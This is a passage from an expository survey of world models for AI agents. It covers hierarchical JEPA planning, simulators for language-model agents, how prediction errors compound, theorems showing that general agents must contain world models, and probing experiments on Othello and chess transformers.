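The computer scientist Zhu Jun, quoted in 科技日报, compares the data for world models to a pyramid. The huge base is internet video, from which a model can learn that cups don't float upwards. The tiny top is recordings of robot actions, and only from these can a model learn whether a particular grip will slip. V-JEPA 2's training is split in the same way. The model learns mostly about what usually happens, and 62 hours of robot recordings connect this to what a robot can do.

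### Planning on several timescales

A JEPA can predict well and still fail to reach a distant goal. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) trained a small JEPA on Super Mario Bros. It predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of nearby targets. When the goal was farther into the level, it couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. Distance between representations is a poor guide when the route to the goal is indirect. For example, if a wall separates a robot from a cupboard it needs to reach, the robot may have to move away from the cupboard first.

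*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes LeCun and other researchers at AMI Labs, tackles this with a stack of JEPAs. Each level has its own representation space, and one step at a higher level covers two steps at the level below. The top level searches for a few coarse actions that would end near the goal. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which finds the motor commands. The agent carries out some of these, looks again and makes a new plan. In the kitchen, the top level might set "next to the cupboard" as a target while the bottom level works out how to turn the wheels.

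In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze using images. A three-level stack of JEPAs succeeded on 73% of tasks, compared with 18% for a single-level JEPA, and used less computation for planning. The higher levels had discarded the legs' positions, which change too fast to predict far ahead, and kept the robot's position in the maze.

Zhang and colleagues also tested coarser steps and coarser representations separately. When they planned on a single level but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's space, the best success rates were between 22% and 31%. When they planned on three timescales but used the same representation for all of them, the robot's success rate was only a little over half of H-JEPA's. Most of the improvement therefore depended on combining the two.

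More levels didn't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data for the upper levels.

Recordings from many different rooms caused a subtler form of collapse. Within any one clip, the room is the easiest thing to predict because it never changes. The encoder therefore represented the room and left out the moving robot arm, and the resulting plans were no better than leaving the arm still. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because the representations of different rooms were still well spread out. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by also training the model to infer which action came between two successive representations, which it can't do unless the representations include the arm. With this change, the two-level version planned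 arm movements closer to a human operator's than the single-level version did. They made this comparison on recorded video and describe a test on a physical robot as the next step.

Searching for a good plan takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the refinement with a network that proposes plans in one pass, and picks the best of several proposals. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) saves time by predicting the outcome of a whole plan at once instead of step by step, and reports an average success rate of 96.5% on four simulated tasks. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model to both suggest actions and predict their results, and reports that this raised success on long tasks from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2% and made planning 32 times faster.

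### Predicting terminals, web pages and tools

Litman notes that irrelevant detail is less of a problem in text than in images, and cites LeCun's view that language is already a compressed record of what people know. For an agent that works on a computer, most of the environment is text or can be converted to text. The agent's actions are commands, clicks and calls to tools such as a search engine, and its observations are the results. A language model can serve as a world model if it learns to predict those results as text.

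*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two such models, the larger with 397 billion parameters. They cover seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. The model f takes a description of the environment c, all the observations and actions so far, and the agent's latest action, and predicts the next observation:

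ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

To predict that an agent's Python script will run out of memory and crash, for example, a world model has to work out how much memory the script's arrays will use. If the agent taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, the model writes the code for the checkout page that would appear.

Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model first learned to continue the recordings, then learned to reason in words before predicting, and finally received rewards for accurate predictions. Some of the recordings are public terminal sessions, and the people typing may have known things about their machines that never appeared on the screen, so a model that learns from them faces the same problem as a robot that learns from Ana.

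The Qwen team mainly uses the model to train other agents. A simulated computer can't lose real files, and its designers can give it any fault. In one example, the instructions specify only 2 GB of free disk space, so a large download finishes but fails during unpacking. In others, the simulator returns incomplete search results, so the agent has to keep looking. The team reports that agents gained more from training that included such simulations than from training in real environments alone. It also found, on seven sets of tasks, that a model became a better agent after later training if it had first learned to predict environments.

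### Interactive video

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video that responds to a user's actions as it plays, which makes them world models in a sense that ordinary video generators are not. Genie 3, from 2025, ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for several minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* that it adds sound and more realistic physics, but that only selected testers can use it so far. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent, and users can change the weather or add characters by describing what they want.

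Models like Genie can generate many different environments, while Dreamer learns one at a time. A robot could practise in thousands of generated kitchens, and its designers could simulate what would happen if the dishwasher started to leak. Genie outputs ordinary video, which people can watch, unlike the representations that V-JEPA 2 predicts. Designers could therefore use it to test any agent that uses a camera.

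A model can generate a convincing picture of a leak that shows the water going to the wrong place, and the field has no agreed way to measure such errors. 科技日报 reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots and self-driving vehicles. It found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some of their creators were also competing on them.

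### How errors grow

An agent that plans several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into its model to get the next one. If each prediction has a 98% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the whole sequence has about an 82% chance of being right after ten steps (0.98¹⁰) and a 36% chance after fifty.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a more general bound. Let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1, and suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly. Let ε be the largest possible error in the probability it assigns to any event at the next step. For a plan of H steps, its prediction of the total reward is then wrong by at most

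½ H(H − 1) ε

With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step plan, and at most 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a hundred-step plan. The bound grows with the square of the plan's length because a longer plan has more steps where the model can go wrong, and each mistake can affect all the remaining rewards. This is the worst case; in a kitchen, many small errors cancel out or don't matter.

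Prediction errors build up over many steps, so agents usually look only a short way ahead. Dreamer predicts a few steps and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that. V-JEPA 2 makes a new plan after every movement, so a real observation replaces the predicted one before the errors grow. H-JEPA instead looks just as far ahead with fewer predictions, each covering a longer time.

A planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, but that estimate may be high only because the model is wrong about the plan. Decision theorists call the resulting overestimation the optimiser's curse. Suppose a robot compares 10 plans, each worth 5 points, using a model whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5 points on average. With 100 such plans it will be about 7.5, but the robot will still get 5.

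A world model's errors do more harm when some plans are worse than others and the biggest errors are about unfamiliar plans, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game. A more thorough search can then lead to worse decisions. Designers can limit the damage by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. They can also keep plans close to behaviour in the training data, where the model is more likely to be right, as *WARP-JEPA* does with its proposals.

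### Do agents benefit from a world model?

Experiments in 2026 show that language-model agents often do worse when they can predict the result of an action before taking it, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that in principle they should do no worse, since they could always ignore the prediction. In January, Cheng Qian and colleagues gave agents a world model to consult as a tool. Some consulted it less than 1% of the time. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and their performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when the tool was available or when they had to use it. Their main difficulties were deciding when to simulate and what to conclude from the result.

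In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared ReAct, a simple scheme in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, with two earlier methods that add a world model to an agent. They used three language models and two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld's household tasks and a set of science experiments. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, the agent with the world model solved fewer tasks on its first attempt than ReAct. With one language model, for instance, ReAct solved 39% of the household tasks, while one world-model method solved 50% and the other 25%.

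Their own method proposes several actions and predicts one step ahead for each. An evaluator gives each predicted result a score C from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the system weights the actions in proportion to exp(−C/10). Two actions with scores of 20 and 40 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A final model receives the predictions and weights and chooses what to do. This method beat ReAct in five of six comparisons, in one case by 66% to 20%. The system also stores lessons from earlier attempts, so these figures don't isolate the effect of prediction.

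Lu and colleagues' analysis helps explain why a better world model may not produce a better agent. The agent can lose reward because its list of candidate actions leaves out the good one, because its predictions or their scores are wrong, or because it ignores a sound comparison when making the final choice. Improving the world model addresses only the predictions, so if the robot never thinks of asking Ben, more accurate predictions about doors won't make it ask.

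Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent always follows its world model. Two language models with 8 billion parameters had to call software tools with the right settings. Averaged over three benchmarks, always following the world model reduced success from 63% to 51% for one model and from 74% to 51% for the other. Most of the drop came from one benchmark, where success fell from around 70% to just over 20%. On the other two, one model improved slightly and the other got worse. A world model can therefore help with some tasks and greatly reduce success on others, so an agent needs a way to tell when to follow it.

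A robot's past failures may not be enough to show whether its world model or its planning method is at fault. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the dishwasher is locked, so the robot always spends a long time searching the cupboard. To identify the cause, one would have to know what the robot would have done with a perfect model and how that would have turned out, but its records contain only the actions it took. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some simple two-step worlds, no quantity of such records can separate the two causes. The model may even be wrong only about actions the robot never takes, in which case the robot would have to try the dishwasher door to reveal the error.

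Overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error can make the worse one look better, while a huge error about the colour of the tiles may change nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore judge each decision separately. The agent has a usual behaviour, and it switches to the one its world model recommends only if

S − B − ξ > 0

S is the advantage the model predicts, B bounds how far the model's errors could distort it, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. If the model predicts that trying the dishwasher first would gain 2 points, with B = 1.5 and ξ = 0.2, the robot should try it. If B is 3, the robot should keep to its habit and put some effort into checking the prediction. The agent sets B from earlier comparisons in which the true result was known, which limits how often it will accept a change that doesn't help.

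With this rule, both models succeeded on about 92% of tasks on average. Following the world model only when it was confident gave success rates of 69% and 73%, little different from the 63% and 74% the agents achieved without a world model. A reliable check needs about four times as much evidence to certify an advantage half as large.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent should predict a tool's response at all. Search results are hard to predict because they depend on changing websites and hidden rankings, and the agent can usually just run the search. In their view, the agent's own notes cause more trouble, because agents record guesses as facts or keep plans that the evidence has contradicted. Their model examines each proposed thought and action and predicts whether it will advance the task, usefully reduce uncertainty or do neither.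 If the prediction is neither, the model rewrites both the thought and the action before the agent proceeds.

This raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. The alternatives were ReAct and two methods that generate several attempts and pick one. None of them predicted tool responses, so the results support checking an agent's reasoning but don't show that predicting responses is useless. Prediction still has a clear advantage when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no copy.

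## Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Some language-model agents did worse when they had a world model to consult, which raises the question of whether an agent needs one. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at its surroundings and react to what it finds. Intelligent behaviour can emerge from this loop without any explicit internal representation. A kitchen robot of this kind, looking for a mug, would open a door, look inside, and try the next door if it saw no mug.

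Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept that Brooks's position has gained much support from the success of model-free agents, which handle a wide range of tasks without anyone having to build a model for them. His position also appeals to engineers because accurate models of real environments are hard to learn. But some model-free agents seem to have learned a model anyway, like the Sokoban player whose network represents its future moves. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that any sufficiently general agent must learn one.

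### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 critique by John Wentworth, point out that the theorem proves much less than the title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The title's claim depends on interpreting this assignment of actions to states as a model of the environment.

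A constant policy meets that standard too. Suppose a robot's only job is to keep a cupboard door shut, and it does this by leaning on it all day. The door's position is predictable and the policy is deterministic, but the policy contains no information about the kitchen. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) describes the same problem and notes that such policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires several coordinated steps.

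Representation theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in the 1950s, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But those beliefs are only the ones that fit the agent's choices, and they may be false. It may even be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random.

### What the newer theorem assumes

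Richens and colleagues start from competence, which an observer can measure. They make four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state.
- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A kitchen with breakable mugs doesn't qualify, because no action puts a broken mug back together.
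- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "go to the cupboard and take out the mug, or find Ben and ask him". The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal into account. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve.

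The number δ limits the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible performance. If the best possible robot would deliver the mug in 80% of attempts, a robot with δ = 0.1 must deliver it in at least 72%. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned, what it is made of, or whether its preferences are rational. They define a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of every transition probability T(s, a, s′).

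### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose someone wants to find out what the robot's policy implies about the sticking cupboard door, which opens with probability p = 0.9 on each pull. They ask the robot to pull the door ten times, shutting it after each opening, and give it two ways to succeed. It can beep first and then get at most k openings, or flash a light first and then get more than k. Its first action commits it to one of the two.

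For k = 8, the chance of more than eight openings is 0.736, so the robot should flash its light. For k = 9, the chance of more than nine is 0.349, so it should beep. An optimal robot therefore flashes for every k up to 8 and beeps from 9 onwards. Dividing the switching point, 9, by the 10 pulls gives 0.9.

The exact match is partly luck, since any p between about 0.84 and 0.93 would put the switch in the same place. With 100 pulls, the robot would switch at k = 90, which narrows the range to 0.894 to 0.904. By asking about every state, action and outcome in this way, the questioner can reconstruct the whole transition model. They only need to know what the robot would do first, so they can do this without having the robot pull the door or looking inside the robot.

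The argument uses each of the assumptions. The robot can always return to the door for another pull because it can get from any state to any other. The probability is the same on every pull because the environment doesn't change. The first action gives a clear answer because the policy is deterministic.

A robot that is less than optimal gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5 it may choose either alternative at k = 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651. It might then switch at 10 instead of 9, and the estimate would be 1. In general, if p̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

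|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N pulls has a depth of 2N + 1, so ten pulls correspond to n = 21. The bound for the door is then 0.095 for an optimal robot and 0.134 for one with δ = 0.5. With 1,000 pulls, the bound falls to 0.03 even for δ = 0.9. So an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible on goals this long must still have an accurate model of its environment.

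*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler questions are enough. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. Given a choice between 21 openings in a row and one failure to open, an optimal robot chooses the openings, because their chance is 0.9²¹, or 0.109, and the chance of a failure is 0.1. It would not choose 22 openings in a row, which have a chance of 0.098. These two choices place p, the chance of an opening, between about 0.897 and 0.901. The bound on the error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

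### Short-sighted agents

None of this applies to an agent whose goals must all be reached at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals can't be used to bound any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pulling and pushing the cupboard door work equally often, a robot that pulls is optimal whether both work 1% of the time or 99%.

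The theorem therefore doesn't refute Brooks's view for agents that only react to what is in front of them. It also doesn't cover a robot with a single long task. A robot that always checks the dishwasher and then the cupboard may do its job well, but an observer couldn't infer from this fixed routine how often the doors stick. The argument requires an agent that can pursue many different goals and choose sensibly between alternatives.

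### Agents that fail at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. The extraction program then queried each agent's policy using a simpler version of the either-or goals. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50. For agents with 500 steps, the average errors at the same depths were 0.171 and 0.157.

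Making the goals deeper than 50 hardly helped either group, probably because the agents' own knowledge was imperfect. Each agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from its wandering. Richens and colleagues show that the extraction method recovers an agent's own model, mistakes included, when the agent acts consistently with that model. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method, but it can't show that an agent needs a model, because the experimenters had given every agent one.

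Every agent also failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption that δ is below 1 for every goal. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that such failures are normal. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, it will exceed any permitted failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For instance, a robot that is 95% as good as possible at one step is only 0.6% as good as possible at a goal that requires the step a hundred times (0.95¹⁰⁰).

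They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. When the agent does well on these goals, its policy must contain an accurate estimate of the transition's probability. At a depth of 100, their bound on the error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem. However, the certifier must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. The procedure therefore shows where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

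Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze with 625 positions, where the agent's transitions had passed this check. The agent took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and unlock the door. When they placed a pen and paper where transitions had failed the check, the agent often went round in loops. An agent that works in a large environment can thus have an accurate model of some parts and a useless one of others.

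Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over many questions, and allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose a robot bets on whether something will happen, and let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the robot makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with a probability of 0.9, m is 0.4, and a robot that makes the wrong bet 10% of the time has a regret of 0.089. For an event with a probability of 0.51, even a robot that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only 0.039. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but it can bet wrongly when the two are almost equally likely.

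Nayebi uses this to derive a bound on the average error of the recovered transition model. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of tries grows, and the other is proportional to the average regret. With one choice of the constants, an average regret of 0.02 adds as much as 0.03 to the bound, however long the goals are. Richens and colleagues could compensate for a high failure rate with longer goals, but only because they assumed that the agent never exceeded that rate on any goal.

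### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that answers every either-or question by flipping a coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate on each, even though its answers provide no information.

Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap is large enough. Cifuentes gives an example with p = 0.35, 20 tries and δ = 0.2. The agent must favour any alternative whose chance of success is above 0.625, so it favours "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, and can favour either at k = 6 and k = 7. The last k at which it favours "more than k" could be 5, 6 or 7, which gives estimates of p of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. Randomising makes the agent's knowledge harder to infer, but the error still goes to zero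 as the goals get longer.

Cifuentes shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. A blindfolded robot could choose its bet about the cupboard door and then move at random. It would eventually pull the door ten times, and its chance of winning would be as high as if it could see. To choose the right bet, it would still need to know how often the door opens.

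The result depends on the robot having no deadline, so that wandering isn't penalized, and on the goals referring to the true state. The robot can't see that state, so it could achieve a goal without ever knowing it had. Cifuentes points out that the result doesn't hold if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks the same to the robot, it can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing anything about doors. Real robots have deadlines, and much of their training signal comes from what their sensors can detect, so we can probably learn little about them from Cifuentes's extension to hidden states.

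Nayebi's approach to hidden states fits such a robot better, because its tests, taken from predictive state representations, concern only actions and observations. The robot bets on whether a test will succeed, for example whether it will see a mug if it looks in the cupboard. To have low average regret, the robot must bet correctly on most tests that aren't close calls.

These bets give only limited information about the probabilities. If a robot bets on seeing the mug, an observer can infer that the chance is above one half, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. More tests may not settle this. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which some of the probabilities differ but the best bet is the same on every possible test. An observer couldn't tell from even an optimal agent's bets which environment the agent was in.

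The remedy is to offer the robot a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the test to a lottery that wins 75% of the time, but prefers a lottery that wins 85% of the time to the test, its probability for the test lies between 75% and 85%. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). If the agent has no regret and there are ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

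### What memory has to keep apart

When part of the state is hidden, a capable agent must also remember the information that bears on it. Suppose the robot faces two closed doors, and Ben has just said either that he put the mug in the dishwasher or that he left it in the cupboard. The camera image is the same in both cases. If Ben is right nine times out of ten, the chance of finding the mug in the dishwasher is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

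If both histories leave the robot's memory in the same condition, it will bet on the dishwasher with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the robot's average regret over the two cases is 0.44. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent whose memory merges histories that call for opposite confident bets must have regret in proportion to how often such cases arise. The standard theory of POMDPs shows that a belief state is enough for acting well. Nayebi's result is a partial converse, because it shows that an agent can't act well without keeping some of the same distinctions. It applies only to distinctions that the tasks test, so the robot can forget what Ben said if nobody ever asks for the mug.

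Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. The result applies if the agent's performance is within a certain margin of optimal, and this margin is wider if the agent is likely to reach the state early and if the wrong action there greatly reduces performance.

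The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork, with one goal above and one below. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one. An agent without memory reached the right goal in 19% of episodes. This is worse than the 50% it would have achieved by picking either branch, because what it learned with normal actions conflicted with what it learned with swapped ones, and this often kept it from committing to a branch. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and the best of them saw only the last three steps. An agent without memory succeeded every time when it was told whether the actions were swapped.

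When an agent first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not detect from the agent's internal activity whether the actions were swapped, as expected, since the corridor gives no clue. When the agents with memory returned to the fork after trying a branch, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. For the agent without memory, its accuracy stayed at chance.

An agent can tell two environments apart without knowing how each one works. Yamin and colleagues therefore need a further assumption to prove that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, which is that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of extra goals that test the next step. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one agent's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a decoder that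 ignored the memory. For the agent without memory, both error rates were 28%. ForkWorld has a single hidden fact that decides everything, so it illustrates the theorems but doesn't show how much a household robot would have to remember.

### Information in a policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". They mean that a general agent ends up with a world model, even if it was trained without one, as the Sokoban player was. They also argue that this weakens the case for avoiding explicit models, because an agent that has to learn the environment's dynamics anyway might as well learn them directly. On their account, building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where nobody can learn such a model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks.

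The theorem does not show that the agent uses the information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could, for example, act from a huge table that lists the best first action for every goal. The questioner could recover the door's probability by finding where "flash" changes to "beep" in the table, although no part of the table predicts anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that any action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. But a world model has to let the agent itself make predictions, so information that only an outsider can extract doesn't clearly count.

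Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store an answer to each one in a table. An agent that handles new goals must compute its answers, and a reusable model of the environment is the obvious way to do so. This makes an internal model likely but does not prove that there is one. The theorem is also compatible with much of Brooks's position. He denied that a robot needs explicit representations, and the theorem allows for a policy that has no separate component for them. However, it does imply that a general agent must learn how its environment behaves.

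Poor choices don't prove that an agent has a poor world model, because it may have a good model and plan badly with it. The method is also not yet practical for large environments. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each of which needs its own series of questions, and a real kitchen would have vastly more.

### Rare events, counterfactuals and changed environments

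A capable agent may know nothing about unlikely outcomes. Suppose a dishwasher leaks on one cycle in a thousand. Over 100 cycles there is a 90% chance of no leak, so an optimal robot bets on "at most k leaks" for every k, including zero. The leak probability recovered from its bets is zero, as it would be for any leak rate below about 0.7%. The robot would have to distinguish a rare leak from an impossible one only if its goals were longer. Richens and colleagues note that, for any finite goal depth, some transitions can be so improbable that the agent doesn't need to learn them. These could include the accidents its designers care about most.

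A policy also reveals only some kinds of causal knowledge. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the effects of interventions from it, provided that the environment's transition probabilities describe interventions. Counterfactuals are harder to recover because they concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the past.

Suppose pulling and pushing the cupboard door each work half the time, because a hidden catch falls into a new position before every attempt. In one kitchen the catch blocks both movements or neither, and in another it always blocks exactly one. If the robot pulls and the door stays shut, pushing would also have failed in the first kitchen but would have worked in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both kitchens, so even a robot with a perfect transition model couldn't tell from it whether pushing would have worked. It would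 need to know how the same hidden cause affects different actions. The problem disappears only if the outcome of every action is certain.

Adapting to a changed environment also takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The transition model that the 2025 theorem recovers can lack part of that knowledge, because it doesn't always show how simultaneous events are causally related.

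For example, a red light on the dishwasher may be on whenever the door is locked. The robot can learn exactly when both will change and plan for any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the lock switches on the light or the light's circuit holds the lock shut. But if Ana disconnects the light, the robot can't predict whether the door will open unless it knows which of these is true.

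## How to tell whether a trained network contains a world model

Reconstructing a transition model from an agent's choices is impractical in large environments, and researchers mostly use other tests. They look for the state of the world in a trained network's activations, check whether its outputs fit a consistent world, or teach it a new task and see what it carries over.

Most of these experiments use networks trained to continue sequences, such as the moves of a game. Researchers usually look for a representation of the current state, which *MetaOthello* (2026) describes as the working definition of a world model in interpretability.

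### Why good predictions are not enough

A program can predict legal next steps almost perfectly without any information about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when that column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

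A test of single moves won't reveal that a program can't tell an empty board from a half-full one, because both boards allow the same next moves. The boards differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal. A network that gave exactly the right set of legal moves after every possible sequence would have recovered the rules completely, but a network that is right 99% of the time hasn't necessarily recovered 99% of the rules.

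### Reading the state from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which each move flips the opponent's discs trapped between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network was never given a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games.

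The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on 1.7%, but the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when used on an untrained network.

Comparison with an untrained network is important because even an untrained network's activations preserve some information about the input. A robot's camera image already contains the mug's location, so a powerful enough probe might find the mug in the activations of a robot that had learned nothing. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues, illustrated by the robot vacuum cleaner, therefore includes checks that the supposed world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

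A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The alteration reduced the average number of errors, judged against the new board, from 2.7 to 0.12.

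The linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A white disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can pick out white discs on both turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc just by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

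A failed probe may mean only that the researcher guessed the wrong format for the network's representation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), for example, the task had explicit constraints on groups of cells, and the network represented the groups instead of the individual cells.

Even in Othello, the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and it did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the network's moves in late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that it uses several methods at once.

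### Information a network may not use

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves and used linear probes to read the board from the final layer. They compared the change in activations that would make the decoded board more accurate with the change that would improve the predicted move. The two changes were almost at right angles in every network, so making the decoded board more accurate would do little to improve the move, and vice versa. Training a network to make its board easier to read also had a negligible effect on whether it followed the rules.

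When these networks made an illegal move, the decoded board often showed that the move was illegal. For a network trained on 16 million human games, this was true of 81% of the illegal moves it made against one type of opponent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks. But they decoded it only from the final layer, and a network could use the board earlier in its calculation. Changing the board in earlier layers, as in the Othello experiments, would be a more direct test.

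Language models can also fail to use information that a researcher can find in their activations. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk across it. As the walk went on, the models' representations of the words came to match the grid. When the models continued the walk directly, they reliably named a neighbouring word. When the walk was part of a user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, they did much worse, although their activations represented the grid equally well.

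In a harder task, the models were given examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. The open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, had some success but were still unreliable. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe can read it but it has no effect on the response.

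### Consistent behaviour and detours

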